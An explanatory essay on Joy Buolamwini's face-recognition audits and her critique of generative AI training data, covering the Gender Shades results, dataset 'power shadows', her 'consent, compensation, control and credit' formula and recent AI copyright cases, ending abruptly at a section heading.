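# Joy Buolamwini on generative AI, data consent and creators' rights

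## From auditing face recognition to criticising generative AI

Joy Buolamwini is a Ghanaian-American-Canadian computer scientist and poet who studies how AI systems fail and whom the failures hurt. She became known for testing commercial face-analysis software, which made most of its mistakes on darker-skinned women. In 2023 and 2024 she extended her criticism to generative AI, which learns patterns from very large sets of examples to produce text, images, sound or video. She objects to developers gathering many of those examples without asking the people who made them, and to outputs such as cloned voices and stereotyped pictures. She asks AI companies to respect creators' consent, compensation, control and credit.

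Her criticism of generative AI grew out of the earlier work on faces and borrows most of its vocabulary from it.

### The white mask and the coded gaze

As a graduate student at the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Buolamwini took a class that gave students six weeks to build something inspired by science fiction. She built the Aspire Mirror, a sheet of half-silvered glass that laid another face, such as a lion's or Serena Williams's, over the viewer's reflection. She told the podcast SuperDataScience in *Unmasking A.I. Injustice, with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* (2023) that she wanted the image to follow her head, but the face-tracking software she had downloaded did not reliably find her face. It did find a white mask she had in her office around Halloween. She had run into a similar problem in college, and recalled in a 2018 article for the New York Times that she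 borrowed her white roommate's face to finish an assignment with a robot.

An incident like this proves little by itself, because lighting, pose or camera angle could also explain it. But when she uploaded her profile picture from a TED talk to several companies' online demonstrations, some found no face and the others labelled her male. She described these failures in a long interview on the US public-radio programme Fresh Air, in the episode *Remembering First Lady Rosalynn Carter* (2023).

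Buolamwini calls what she suspected the "coded gaze", meaning the priorities, preferences and sometimes prejudices that the makers of a technology build into it. The phrase follows "male gaze" and "white gaze". Her example on Fresh Air was colour film, which manufacturers once calibrated against a picture of a white woman, the "Shirley card", so darker skin came out badly. By her account, this was due more to inattention than to physics, since the chemistry improved after furniture and chocolate companies complained that they could not tell their shades of brown apart in photographs.

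In 2016 she founded the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), which combines research, art and campaigning against harmful uses of AI. She described these years in a memoir, *Unmasking AI* (2023).

### Gender Shades

To find out whether her own case was typical, Buolamwini worked with Timnit Gebru, then a computer-vision researcher at Microsoft. Their paper, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), began with two existing benchmarks, the shared sets of test images on which developers compare their systems. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the US government's IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and still score above 95%.

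Buolamwini and Gebru built their own dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. Politicians were suitable because they are public figures whose portraits governments post under permissive licences. The researchers picked six countries where women hold a large share of seats and where most people's skin is towards the dark or light end of the scale: Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa at the dark end, and Iceland, Finland and Sweden at the light end. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the dataset, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%.

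They labelled the faces by skin type instead of race because racial categories vary between countries and each includes many skin tones. They used the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk. Three annotators, including the authors, labelled each photograph, and a board-certified surgical dermatologist gave the definitive skin type. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. This coarse split also reduces the effect of small labelling errors.

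In April and May 2017, they ran the photographs through gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. A gender classifier labels a picture of a face "male" or "female". The table gives the percentage of faces in each group that each classifier mislabelled.

| Classifier | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
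|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The figures in the last column look tolerable, and a company could have advertised them honestly, but they obscure the figures in the first. Darker-skinned women appeared in roughly a fifth of the photographs but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. Buolamwini told SuperDataScience that error rates reached about 47% for women with the darkest skin type, on a task where random guessing would give 50%.

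Buolamwini and Gebru tested the South African portraits separately to check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments might explain the errors. These portraits were sharp and evenly lit, and covered the widest range of skin types. The pattern held, with Microsoft's classifier making no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassifying 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. They did not blame skin colour alone. Darker skin may go along with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data. None of the three companies had described that data.

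Popular accounts tend to omit the study's limits. It tested how accurately products from 2017 guessed gender, which is a different task from recognising who someone is. IBM had a new model ready soon afterwards, and when Buolamwini ran it on the same photographs, the gap was substantially smaller, which counts against the idea that the errors were unavoidable.

Buolamwini (2024) presented later evidence on face recognition itself in *Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, citing figures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on software that checks whether two photographs show the same person. With the algorithm then at the top of the institute's list, West African women aged 65 and over were more than 3,000 times as likely to get a false match as Eastern European men aged 20 to 35. But that ratio compares the worst group with the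 best. The women's risk was 15 times the average across all groups, and some algorithms further down the list were much more accurate for them.

Such errors can put people in jail. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters after a false face-recognition match, and held him for about 30 hours. Buolamwini calls people harmed by AI systems the "excoded". The AJL gave Williams its first Gender Shades Justice Award, which according to TIME's *Joy Buolamwini* comes with $5,000 to spend as the winner likes.

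### Power shadows

The benchmarks were lopsided, though nobody had set out to exclude anyone. Buolamwini argues that a dataset inherits social inequalities from the places where its makers collected the examples, and she calls these inheritances "power shadows". An extract from her book, *Unmasking the bias in facial recognition algorithms*, and the SuperDataScience interview trace how they build up when researchers scrape the web, using software to copy material from websites automatically.

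1. The researchers choose public figures, partly because this seems to raise fewer privacy problems. Public figures are mostly men. At the time of her research, men held 76.7% of parliamentary seats on average.
2. Lighter-skinned people are also over-represented among the powerful. Around a fifth of South African members of parliament would count as white, in a country where Black people make up about 80% of the population.
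3. The researchers need several pictures of each person, say ten. This favours whoever gets the most media coverage, and she argues that the media favour lighter skin.
4. A face detector sorts the downloaded files and discards those in which it finds no face. Detectors fail more often on dark skin, so some of the darker-skinned people who had survived the earlier steps now drop out.

A hypothetical set of 100 public figures, 30 of them darker-skinned, shows how the losses compound. If the ten-picture rule keeps half of the darker-skinned people and 70% of the rest, 15 and 49 remain. If the detector then finds 80% of the first group and 98% of the second, the final set holds 12 darker-skinned people and about 48 others. The darker-skinned share falls from 30% to 20%, even though each step seems routine.

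The fourth step is the most striking, because one biased system helps to build the dataset for the next, but it may matter less than the others. IJB-A was compiled without a face detector in order to limit bias, yet the set was still almost 80% lighter-skinned. The choice of people and the supply of pictures can evidently produce a heavy skew without a detector. Neither her account nor the counts in Gender Shades are enough to determine how much each step adds.

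Better sampling would not remove every power shadow either. Buolamwini's other example in the extract is a model for screening job applicants, which Amazon trained on the records of people it had hired before. Those records were accurate, but they reflected years of preferring men, and the model marked down résumés containing the word "women". Amazon's engineers could not remove the bias, and the company did not adopt the system.

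### From sorting faces to making things

In her 2016 TED talk, Buolamwini still thought mainly as an engineer, and her answer to data that left people out was to add them. She came to doubt this because a perfectly accurate face-recognition system would also be a better tool of surveillance, and people might reasonably want to stay out of it. By the time chatbots and image generators reached the public, she was asking whether anyone had agreed to be in the data.

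Developers train a text generator on a vast amount of writing, much of it scraped from the web. During training, the program receives a passage with the next word (in practice, often a fragment of a word) missing and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. It then adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the word the author wrote would have received a slightly higher probability. After a huge number of these adjustments, the parameters capture grammar, facts and habits of style. To write, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats.

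For many image generators, the developer instead adds random speckle to captioned pictures and trains the program to remove it, using the captions as a guide. The trained program can then turn pure speckle into a new picture, guided by a caption that someone types. A large model trained once on broad data like this and then adapted by developers to many uses is called a foundation model. On Democracy Now!'s *How AI Is Enabling Racism & Sexism*, Buolamwini said that such systems learn patterns from examples ("here's a sentence, here's a whole book") and pick up "the good, the bad and the ugly".

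Gender classifiers and generators both learn from examples, but the origin of those examples matters more for a generator, mainly because of what it produces. A classifier returns one of two labels, and the word "female" does not compete with the photographs used to train it. A generator produces the same kind of thing it was trained on, so an illustrator whose drawings helped train it may find it producing drawings in her style for customers who might otherwise have hired her.

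Bias is also harder to measure in generative AI. Buolamwini and Gebru could count errors because each photograph had a correct label, but a request for a picture of a chief executive has no single correct result. A skew in the training data appears in what the picture shows.

Developers also can't easily undo a bad choice of data. Deleting a drawing from the training set does not change a model already trained on it, and the drawing's influence is hard to remove from the model because training spreads it over many parameters. The sure remedy is to retrain the model without the drawing, which is expensive. This gives some support to Buolamwini's statement about foundation models on Democracy Now! that "we need a start-over".

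The origin of the data already mattered in face recognition, because faces are among the most personal kinds of data. But generative AI widened the group of people with a grievance from those whose faces were online to almost anyone who had published a sentence, a song or a picture.

### Her statements on generative AI, 2023 to 2024

- June 2023: Buolamwini joined President Biden's closed-door discussion of AI in San Francisco. Days later, on Democracy Now!, she objected that popular systems rested on "unconsented data", that companies would not disclose what they had trained on, and that workers who labelled toxic material earned one or two dollars an hour.
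- 26 October 2023: In the Center for Humane Technology's *No One is Immune to AI Harms with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* (2023), she challenged technology leaders who talk of "alignment", the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend, and pressed the case that biased systems endanger marginalised people.
- 31 October 2023: *Unmasking AI* came out. On SuperDataScience the same day, she criticised companies that gather creative work without permission or payment and then profit from it, and said she wanted a term for such AI comparable to "blood diamonds".
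- 7 November 2023: She appeared with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco. The Stanford Daily's *OpenAI CEO, Algorithmic Justice League founder call for responsible and equitable AI* (2023) reported that both warned of the technology's risks, before an audience of more than 75.
- November 2023: Further book interviews followed in The Markup and on Fresh Air. In the latter she called on the United States to lead on "biometric rights", her term for legal protection of a person's face, voice and other bodily data.
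- January 2024: IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked whether she wanted to see a reversal of course on generative AI. She pointed to Facebook, which deleted a billion faceprints around the time of a $650 million settlement over face data.
- March 2024: She told the US Commission on Civil Rights that generative tools make any stored face data more dangerous. The same month she gave a keynote at South by Southwest (SXSW), the technology and arts festival in Austin, Texas.

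When IEEE Spectrum asked about the danger superintelligent AI poses to humanity, she replied that the existential risk that concerned her was the "x-risk of being excoded". She meant autonomous weapons, and systems that kill people slowly by cutting them off from health care, housing and work. She argued in WHYY's *If you have a face, you have a place in the conversation* that these harms can happen without superintelligence.

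## Her case for consent, compensation, control and credit

Buolamwini's first objection to generative AI is that developers copied books, pictures and recordings from the web without asking the people who made them. On Democracy Now!, she objected to this "unconsented data", which she said some would call stolen, and said that the foundations of current AI "need to be excavated". She was thinking of schools, because people at President Biden's roundtable were excited about AI in education, but the available models came from companies that kept their training data secret. A school can test such a product and set rules for its use, but it can't obtain the permission that the developer never sought. Anything built on a foundation model has the same faults as the model, so she wants a "start-over" rather than a repair.

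Paying creators now would be an obvious, cheaper remedy than scrapping a model. A builder who has used someone else's bricks normally pays for them rather than demolishing the house. Buolamwini's best reply would be that payment satisfies only creators who would have agreed to sell, not an illustrator who would have refused at any price. How much this supports scrapping a model depends on how many creators would have refused, which nobody knows because the developers did not ask.

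In *Joy Buolamwini: "We're giving AI companies a free pass"* (MIT Technology Review, October 2023), she says that the companies practise "data colonialism" with "full disregard for consent". Where no law protects data, she says, "it's just pillaged". The comparison is partly about who makes the rules, since she fears that governments will let technology companies write their own, much as colonial powers took land under laws they had drafted themselves. If so, the lack of a law against the copying is a weak defence. The comparison is less apt in another respect, because artists whose pictures a company copies still have the pictures, though they may lose income and a say in how their work is used.

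Buolamwini also wished for a term like "blood diamonds." A diamond that financed a war looks like any other, so a buyer has to ask about its history, and the same is true of a generated picture. The comparison overstates the harm, since blood diamonds financed killing. Buolamwini was not settled on it either, and in the same SuperDataScience interview she tried "dirty AI" instead.

### The cost of inclusion

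Buolamwini had once wanted almost the opposite for face recognition: to add the people whom datasets left out. In her TED talk she called this plan the "incoding movement". In the Ford Foundation's *Fighting the "coded gaze"* she described building tools to help people code "in a more inclusive way".

Being left out of a dataset can be dangerous. She told SuperDataScience about research on pedestrian-detection software for self-driving cars, which was more likely to miss short people and people with darker skin. But she disliked how some companies diversified their data. A Google subcontractor, for example, solicited pictures from homeless people. And after IBM narrowed the gap she found in Gender Shades, she read in The Intercept that the company had worked with the New York police on tools for finding people by skin colour and facial hair. She began to weigh the harm of exclusion against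 a "cost of inclusion", the harm people suffer by being put into a dataset or system, and to defend "the right not to be included".

She gave SuperDataScience two examples of that harm. One was Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested when she was eight months pregnant, after face-recognition software wrongly matched her to a suspect. The other was an artist who spends years perfecting a style that someone else then takes. Neither agreed to be in the system, and in both cases the benefit was meant for someone else.

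Woodruff suffered because the software made a mistake, so a more accurate system would have spared her. Artists, however, suffer more as the imitations improve. Better data, the engineer's usual answer to bias, therefore doesn't help them, and their complaint has to be about permission.

Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who has worked on several Marvel films, told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* (2023) that users of three image generators had used the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski's name in their prompts about 400,000 times by December 2022. This is good evidence of demand for imitations of his style, but it doesn't show how many commissions he lost.

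### The faces she took herself

Buolamwini includes herself in the criticism. She took the Gender Shades portraits from parliamentary websites and told SuperDataScience, "I am implicated in these processes". A law clinic at Boston University had reviewed her method and considered it fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. The people in the pictures were public figures, and some laws allow researchers to use government data.

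The ethical checks were looser than the legal ones. To interview people, she would have needed approval from a university institutional review board, which examines research on human subjects before it starts. She got "a complete pass" for collecting faces because it counted as computer-vision research. She thought such bodily data belonged with medical data, and pointed out that nobody can anonymise a face. But pressing the question would have made work harder for her and for colleagues who wanted to keep the exemption, and she felt some pressure to move on. She later released the labels for her dataset without the photographs, partly because the European Union's data-protection law had since come into force.

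She told IEEE Spectrum that as a student she had no examples of ethical data collection, and that anything online "was there for the taking". She used nearly the same phrase to criticize AI companies in MIT Technology Review.

In her defence, she says that she was not building a company on the pictures. I think that is a difference in kind as far as money and competition go, because a benchmark for testing gender classifiers does not compete with the politicians in it, and none of them lost work. She also used official portraits of people in public office, and far fewer pictures than the AI companies did. There was also a reason not to ask permission, since every refusal would have made the sample less representative. But her case is like the companies' on consent, because the members of parliament did not agree either.

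Data gathered for research can also easily end up in commercial products. According to Ortiz, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney relied on a dataset of 5.8 billion captioned images from LAION, a non-profit organisation that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had helped to fund. The technologist Andy Baio calls such arrangements "data laundering", and Ortiz asked Congress to close the loophole. So a research purpose can't be a sufficient excuse. If Buolamwini's audit was justified, as seems right, it was because it benefited the public and didn't harm the people pictured. Her principle then can't be that all use without consent is wrong, which leaves the question of which uses are.

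### The four Cs

In a November 2023 interview with Nabiha Syed, then chief executive of The Markup, Buolamwini called for creative rights that uphold "consent, compensation, control, and credit" (*'Unmasking AI' and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*). She said artists should get fair pay and decide whether and how others use their work "from the beginning, not as an afterthought". She had a personal stake, having just recorded her first audiobook and joined the Authors Guild and the National Association of Voice Actors.

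She did not define the four terms one by one, but an audiobook can illustrate what they would require. Suppose a narrator has recorded a novel, and a company wants to use the recording to train a speech generator.

| | What the company would do | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Ask her before copying the recording, explain the purpose, and accept a refusal | Relying on a broad clause in the contract she signed to record the novel |
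| Compensation | Pay her for the training use, on top of the recording fee | Offering her a free subscription to the product |
| Control | Keep to her conditions, for example museum guides but no advertising, for two years | Treating one "yes" as permission for every later model |
| Credit | Name her in the public description of the training data | Listing her as "Voice 4" |

Compensation is harder to work out than the table suggests. If the publisher paid the narrator $3,000, that fee covered reading one book. A generator that learned partly from her might read 500 others, and the original fee is little help in valuing that use. The narrator is also not the only person involved, since a novelist wrote the words and the publisher may own the recording. Buolamwini's formula does not specify whose refusal counts when they disagree.

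A company can also honour one of the four and ignore the others, so consent has to come first. A payout after a lawsuit, for example, is compensation without consent. Credit without consent may harm the artist, because customers who see an artist named as the source of a style learn where to get a cheap substitute. The Artists Rights Society's *Code of Conduct for Artificial Intelligence Developers* (2024) asks that nobody use artists' names as prompts, on the grounds that the results compete with the artist for new commissions.

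### Where the formula came from, and what "control" adds

Other artists had been asking for three of the four. The Graphic Artists Guild (2023) based its position on consent, credit and compensation in June 2023, and Ortiz told the Senate that July that companies had used her work "without consent, credit, or compensation". Researchers have since used the same terms. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people working in visual art and design, writing and programming, and describe training without consent, credit or compensation as a common theme in creative workers' accounts of harm.

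A three-part version of the phrase is older than the dispute over AI. *Giving credit for "consent, credit, and compensation" where it's due*, from the newsletter sixpeas, traces it to the Cultural Intellectual Property Rights Initiative, which defends Indigenous and local communities' rights, mainly in textiles and fashion. The Initiative's founder, Monica Boța Moisin, presented the "3Cs' Rule" in a TEDx talk in Munich in December 2017. The uses of the four-part version that the newsletter found all seemed to lead back to Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League. An earlier use of all four words is possible, since the finding rests on web searches and the League had not answered the newsletter's questions.

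When the writer asked about control, the Initiative replied that it is "implicit when the 3Cs are in place". This has some merit, because if consent means agreeing to a particular use after learning what it is, a creator who consents has already set terms.

People often consent once, in general terms, to uses they do not foresee. Ortiz gave the example of Adobe, which trained its image generator Firefly partly on pictures from its own stock library. Adobe could say it had the right to use these pictures, but by her account the contributors could neither opt in nor opt out. They had agreed to sell pictures through the library, and their work was then used to train a product that competes with them. Control would have let them decide separately whether to allow that.

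Creative Commons licences, which let creators publish work under standard conditions, are a working model of this. In Tech Policy Press' *A New Contract for Artists in the Age of Generative AI*, an artist who used them describes setting terms in advance while staying free to allow or refuse other requests. For instance, someone could use an image for free if they gave credit and shared the result just as freely.

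Control also concerns who has to act. Under an opt-out system, a developer may use a work until its owner objects, while under an opt-in system the developer has to ask first. Ortiz argued that opt-out leaves artists to monitor a growing number of companies that keep updating their models, and fails people who are not online or whose pictures were uploaded by someone else. Buolamwini's phrase "from the beginning" suggests an opt-in system.

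Control is also the most demanding of the four Cs. A developer can pay and credit creators after training a model, but if control includes the right to withdraw, the developer must also be able to remove a work from the trained model.

### Her remedies

Buolamwini advised investors and start-ups to adopt "know your data" policies and examine where their data came from. The name is similar to "know your customer", the term for banks' identity checks. Before adopting a model, a start-up would ask who collected the training data, under what licence, and whether the people concerned agreed.

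Such checks can improve a product as well as its ethics. She told Syed about a Canadian start-up that wanted to detect early Alzheimer's disease from voices. It trained its system on native English speakers, and the system then classified some native French speakers as having the disease. Someone who asked whose voices were in the data could have foreseen this. But a start-up can't inspect data that its supplier keeps secret, so the policy would work much better alongside a legal duty to disclose, which Ortiz also requested.

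The idea of "fair trade data" is less developed. Buolamwini raised it by asking what mechanisms could bring it about. With fair-trade coffee, a certifier checks conditions on the farm and customers pay extra for the label. A version for data would need inspectors with access to training sets, agreement on a fair price, and customers who care how the data was obtained.

She does not expect companies to do enough voluntarily. On Democracy Now! she called for the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House published in 2022, to become binding on government agencies and then to become federal law. She told Syed that most discussions of regulation neglect redress for people AI has already harmed. In her spring 2025 lecture at Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, she stressed that protections need to be in legislation because a later president can reverse an executive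 order.

### Deleting faceprints and deleting works

Buolamwini cites Facebook's removal of a billion faceprints as a precedent for deletion. Facebook reached a settlement around that time over Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, and she concluded on Democracy Now! that "laws do make a difference". The timing makes a connection plausible, but it does not establish that the settlement forced Facebook to delete everything it deleted.

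How similar is deleting faceprints to removing works from a generator? A faceprint is a list of numbers that a program computes from pictures of one person's face. To recognise someone in a new photograph, the program computes another list and looks for the closest match among the stored ones. Each faceprint is a separate record, so Facebook could delete one person's without changing anyone else's. The program would then have nothing to match that person against.

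A generator has no record of each drawing comparable to a faceprint, because training spreads the drawing's influence over many parameters. Faceprints are more like the files in a training set, which a developer can delete without changing the finished model. Deleting faceprints does not by itself change the program that computed them, even if the company developed that program with the same users' photographs.

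Ortiz mentioned a better precedent, "algorithmic disgorgement", in a footnote. Under this remedy, a regulator makes a company destroy improperly obtained data and the algorithms it developed from that data. The US Federal Trade Commission has used it in several cases, including one against Everalbum. Ortiz raised it while arguing that making a large model "unlearn" particular examples was intractable and that the remaining option was to start from scratch. The Artists Rights Society also lists disgorgement among the remedies it wants.

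This is much closer to Buolamwini's idea of starting over. But Facebook could give up its faceprints and remain a social network, whereas an AI company that destroys its foundation model loses its main product, and so do the businesses that built on it. The faceprint case supports the more modest claim she made to IEEE Spectrum, that resistance and scrutiny can bring change, but it gives little reason to think that the same change would be as easy for a generative AI company.

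### The apprentice gap

One of Buolamwini's worries would remain even if every developer respected all four Cs. She asked Syed what happens "when entry-level jobs are automated away", and called the result the "apprentice gap". She had recently taken up the guitar again and found she still had callouses from years before. She suggested that people similarly build "professional callouses" through early work that looks mundane, and that if AI does that work, we may be living in "the age of the last masters".

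A studio might hire a junior illustrator to draw backgrounds, and after ten years of that and harder tasks, she can design a whole film. If software draws the backgrounds, the studio has less reason to hire her. At first it can still recruit experienced people from other studios, but if every studio stops hiring juniors, nobody trains the next generation.

Licensing does not solve this problem. The four Cs protect people who already have work worth copying, and a beginner has little to license. A generator trained entirely on drawings that artists willingly sold could replace a beginner just as well.

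Buolamwini offered this as a question, without data. Ortiz reported first-hand that generative AI had affected colleagues from students to veterans, and that some had lost jobs or had their duties and pay cut. She did not single out beginners. People may also learn in other ways, including from AI itself, and not all routine work teaches much. The argument is strongest where judgement comes from repetition and nobody would otherwise pay for the practice.

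### What she told Sam Altman

Buolamwini told Syed she had said to Altman that companies claiming to be responsible "must contend squarely with creative rights". She did not say how Altman responded. The Stanford Daily's report on her Commonwealth Club event with Altman covered their exchanges on elections, regulation and the views of marginalised communities, but did not mention creative rights.

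Altman had already accepted part of the principle in public. Marcus, in *Sam Altman's attitude problem*, quotes him telling the Senate in May 2023 that "creators deserve control over how their creations are used". The next month, as Eslinger reported in *OpenAI To Bar Users From Copying Living Artists, Atty Says* (2023), an OpenAI lawyer said the company would soon stop users from imitating living artists, "even though it's not legally necessary". In a later TED interview, covered in The Decoder's *Paying artists for AI art would be 'cool'*, Altman suggested letting artists opt in to the use of their style and share the revenue.

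These steps mostly concern what users may ask a finished model to produce. Buolamwini's demand starts earlier, with what the company may copy to train the model. Even if an artist blocked every request for pictures in her style, her drawings could still be in the training set.

### Her later interviews

Her views do not seem to have changed since, though she has shifted her focus back to faces and surveillance. At Duke in 2025 she asked "Inclusion into what?" and questioned whether people in Africa who gave the Worldcoin project their biometric data for cryptocurrency had truly consented. This refines her idea of consent, since someone who badly needs the money may agree to terms that a richer person would refuse.

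On the podcast Design Matters the same year, she said that anyone who wants a "consent culture" has to practise one. Her example was a backstage conversation that one participant's AI device had recorded without the other's knowledge. She did not discuss the four Cs, but she returned to the replacement of workers with the story of an eating-disorder charity that dismissed its helpline staff in favour of a chatbot, then had to shut the chatbot down because it gave harmful advice. In April 2026 Sinead Bovell interviewed her for *The Hidden Biases Built Into Every AI System*. The episode's outline includes data brokers, airport face scans, AI photo trends and parents who post pictures of their children, but not creators' rights.

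In 2023 Buolamwini told MIT Technology Review that she fully expected AI companies to scrape her book, poems, voice, newspaper articles and doctoral thesis, and promised to "definitely speak up" if she found any of it in their systems. She did not report finding any on Design Matters two years later. That is weak evidence that the companies haven't used her work, because a writer can't search a training set that a company keeps secret.

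## The replies: fair use, practicality and the limits of copyright

AI companies seldom deny that they copied works without permission, but they say they did not need it. OpenAI told a committee of the UK House of Lords that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", because copyright covers almost everything people write or draw, including forum posts and scraps of code. Mantegna (2024) quotes this submission in *ARTificial*, an essay for the Yale Law Journal's online forum that criticises both the companies' conduct and the artists' legal strategy.

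If OpenAI is right, Buolamwini is asking the public to accept weaker or much more expensive models. But needing copyrighted work doesn't give a company the right to use it, so the developers rely on fair use in the United States.

### Whether training is a kind of reading

US courts weigh four factors in a fair-use case: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. The first factor favours "transformative" copying, which uses the work for a new purpose.

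In an October 2026 post called "Fair use benefits everyone", OpenAI credited fair use with "a critical role in driving innovation" and accused the New York Times, which is suing it, of pursuing "an undeserved payday" (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). OpenAI argues in court that its models learn from works and do not reproduce them. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

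This argument has precedents. A search engine copies whole web pages to build its index, but it shows people links, and nobody reads the index instead of the page. The law professor Matthew Sag points out in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026) that courts have repeatedly allowed such intermediate copying, for plagiarism detectors as well as search engines. Google also won the right to scan entire library books, without permission or payment, so that people could search them. The US Department of Justice took a similar view of language models in a statement it filed in the OpenAI litigation on 1 September 2026. It argued that a developer copies an article to learn statistical patterns, whereas the article's purpose is to inform or entertain readers.

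Two other law professors, Pasquale and Sun (2024), think in *Consent and Compensation* that the comparison with search engines fails. A search engine leads people to the work, while a generator tends to give them a substitute and seldom cites the most similar works in its dataset. OpenAI's figure of 24 is not evidence against this, because a substitute need not be a verbatim copy. For example, an illustrator who loses a commission to an imitation of her style has no copied drawing to present in court.

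Buolamwini makes a moral argument that taking data is still pillage even when no law protects it, so a legal defence does not settle the matter for her. Having relied on fair use for the faces in Gender Shades, she can hardly reject it as such, though she can still object to companies using it to build products that compete with the people whose work they copied. The courts have started to examine that use.

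### What the courts have decided

In Bartz v. Anthropic, a group of authors sued the company that makes the Claude models. In June 2025 federal judge William Alsup ruled in San Francisco that training on their books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) describes. Under this ruling, a developer could buy a book, scan it and train on it against the author's wishes, but could not keep a pirated copy in its library.

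Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026). The settlement covers roughly half a million books, or about $3,000 a book before legal fees, and authors often share that payment with their publishers. The $3,000 figure is not the market price of training, because under Alsup's ruling, a company that had bought every book would have owed the authors nothing more.

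In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also found training highly transformative and ruled for Meta. But he suggested that authors with better evidence might win by showing "market dilution", the harm done when a generator fills a market with works that compete with existing books without copying any particular one. Sag notes that these remarks do not bind other judges, because the decision did not depend on them, and that the parties had not briefed the point.

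The Justice Department calls the dilution theory "deeply flawed" (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). It argues that courts should judge a model's outputs separately from its training, and that a new work in the same genre does no harm that copyright recognises. The second argument is legally strong, because a novelist has never been able to sue a rival for writing another thriller. Yet dilution is the legal theory closest to Buolamwini's complaint on behalf of artists whose style someone else takes. If judges reject it, those artists may lose income and have no legal claim.

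The only US appeals court to rule on AI training so far has decided against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a legal search tool using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors attach to court decisions. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had not made fair use of them, since it was training a system to compete with Westlaw. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, adds that Ross had shut its platform five years earlier because of the cost of the lawsuit.

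The reach of this ruling is disputed. Mills reads it as barring fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. That seems too broad, because the judges took care to say that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported. Ross also competed directly with the one company whose work it used, whereas a chatbot does not compete directly with any single novel. Still, Ross's tool was a search engine, the kind of product for which the defence of intermediate copying has usually worked best. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for misapplying the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

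Two European courts, both ruling at first instance, have considered whether a finished model is itself a copy. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced lyrics from nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the lyrics were memorised in the model's parameters, that this counts as copying, and that the European exception for text and data mining does not cover it. A week earlier, in Getty Images v. Stability AI, the High Court in London had held that Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy because it does not store the pictures it learned from. Getty had dropped its claim about the training for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain.

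| Case | Result | What creators gain, in terms of the four Cs |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Training was fair use, but the pirated library was not | Compensation for piracy, but no right to refuse training |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Meta won because the authors lacked evidence of market harm | Nothing yet, though better evidence could support consent and compensation |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Training a direct competitor was not fair use | Consent, compensation and some control, for whoever owns the copyright |
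| GEMA v. OpenAI | Lyrics memorised in a model are copies | Consent and compensation, for memorised works |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI | The model is not an infringing copy | Nothing |

Credit is missing from the last column. US copyright law gives most authors no general right to be named. Continental European law does give authors this right, but Mantegna says contracts and non-disclosure agreements often get around it.

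In the largest case, Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is still considering whether OpenAI and Microsoft made fair use of books and news articles. The publishers alone assert rights in 10.8 million works. On 6 November 2026 he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, which *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) sorts by side. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and PEN America support the plaintiffs, while the American Library Association, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Authors Alliance support OpenAI, so writers' groups are on both sides. The Wikimedia Foundation argues that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

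In California, music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. The judge seemed open to the company's fair-use defence at one hearing but called its arguments "slippery" at a later one, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Meanwhile, creators and publishers continue to file new suits. In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, Harfield (2026) counted eight new AI copyright suits that month.

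### Asking billions of owners

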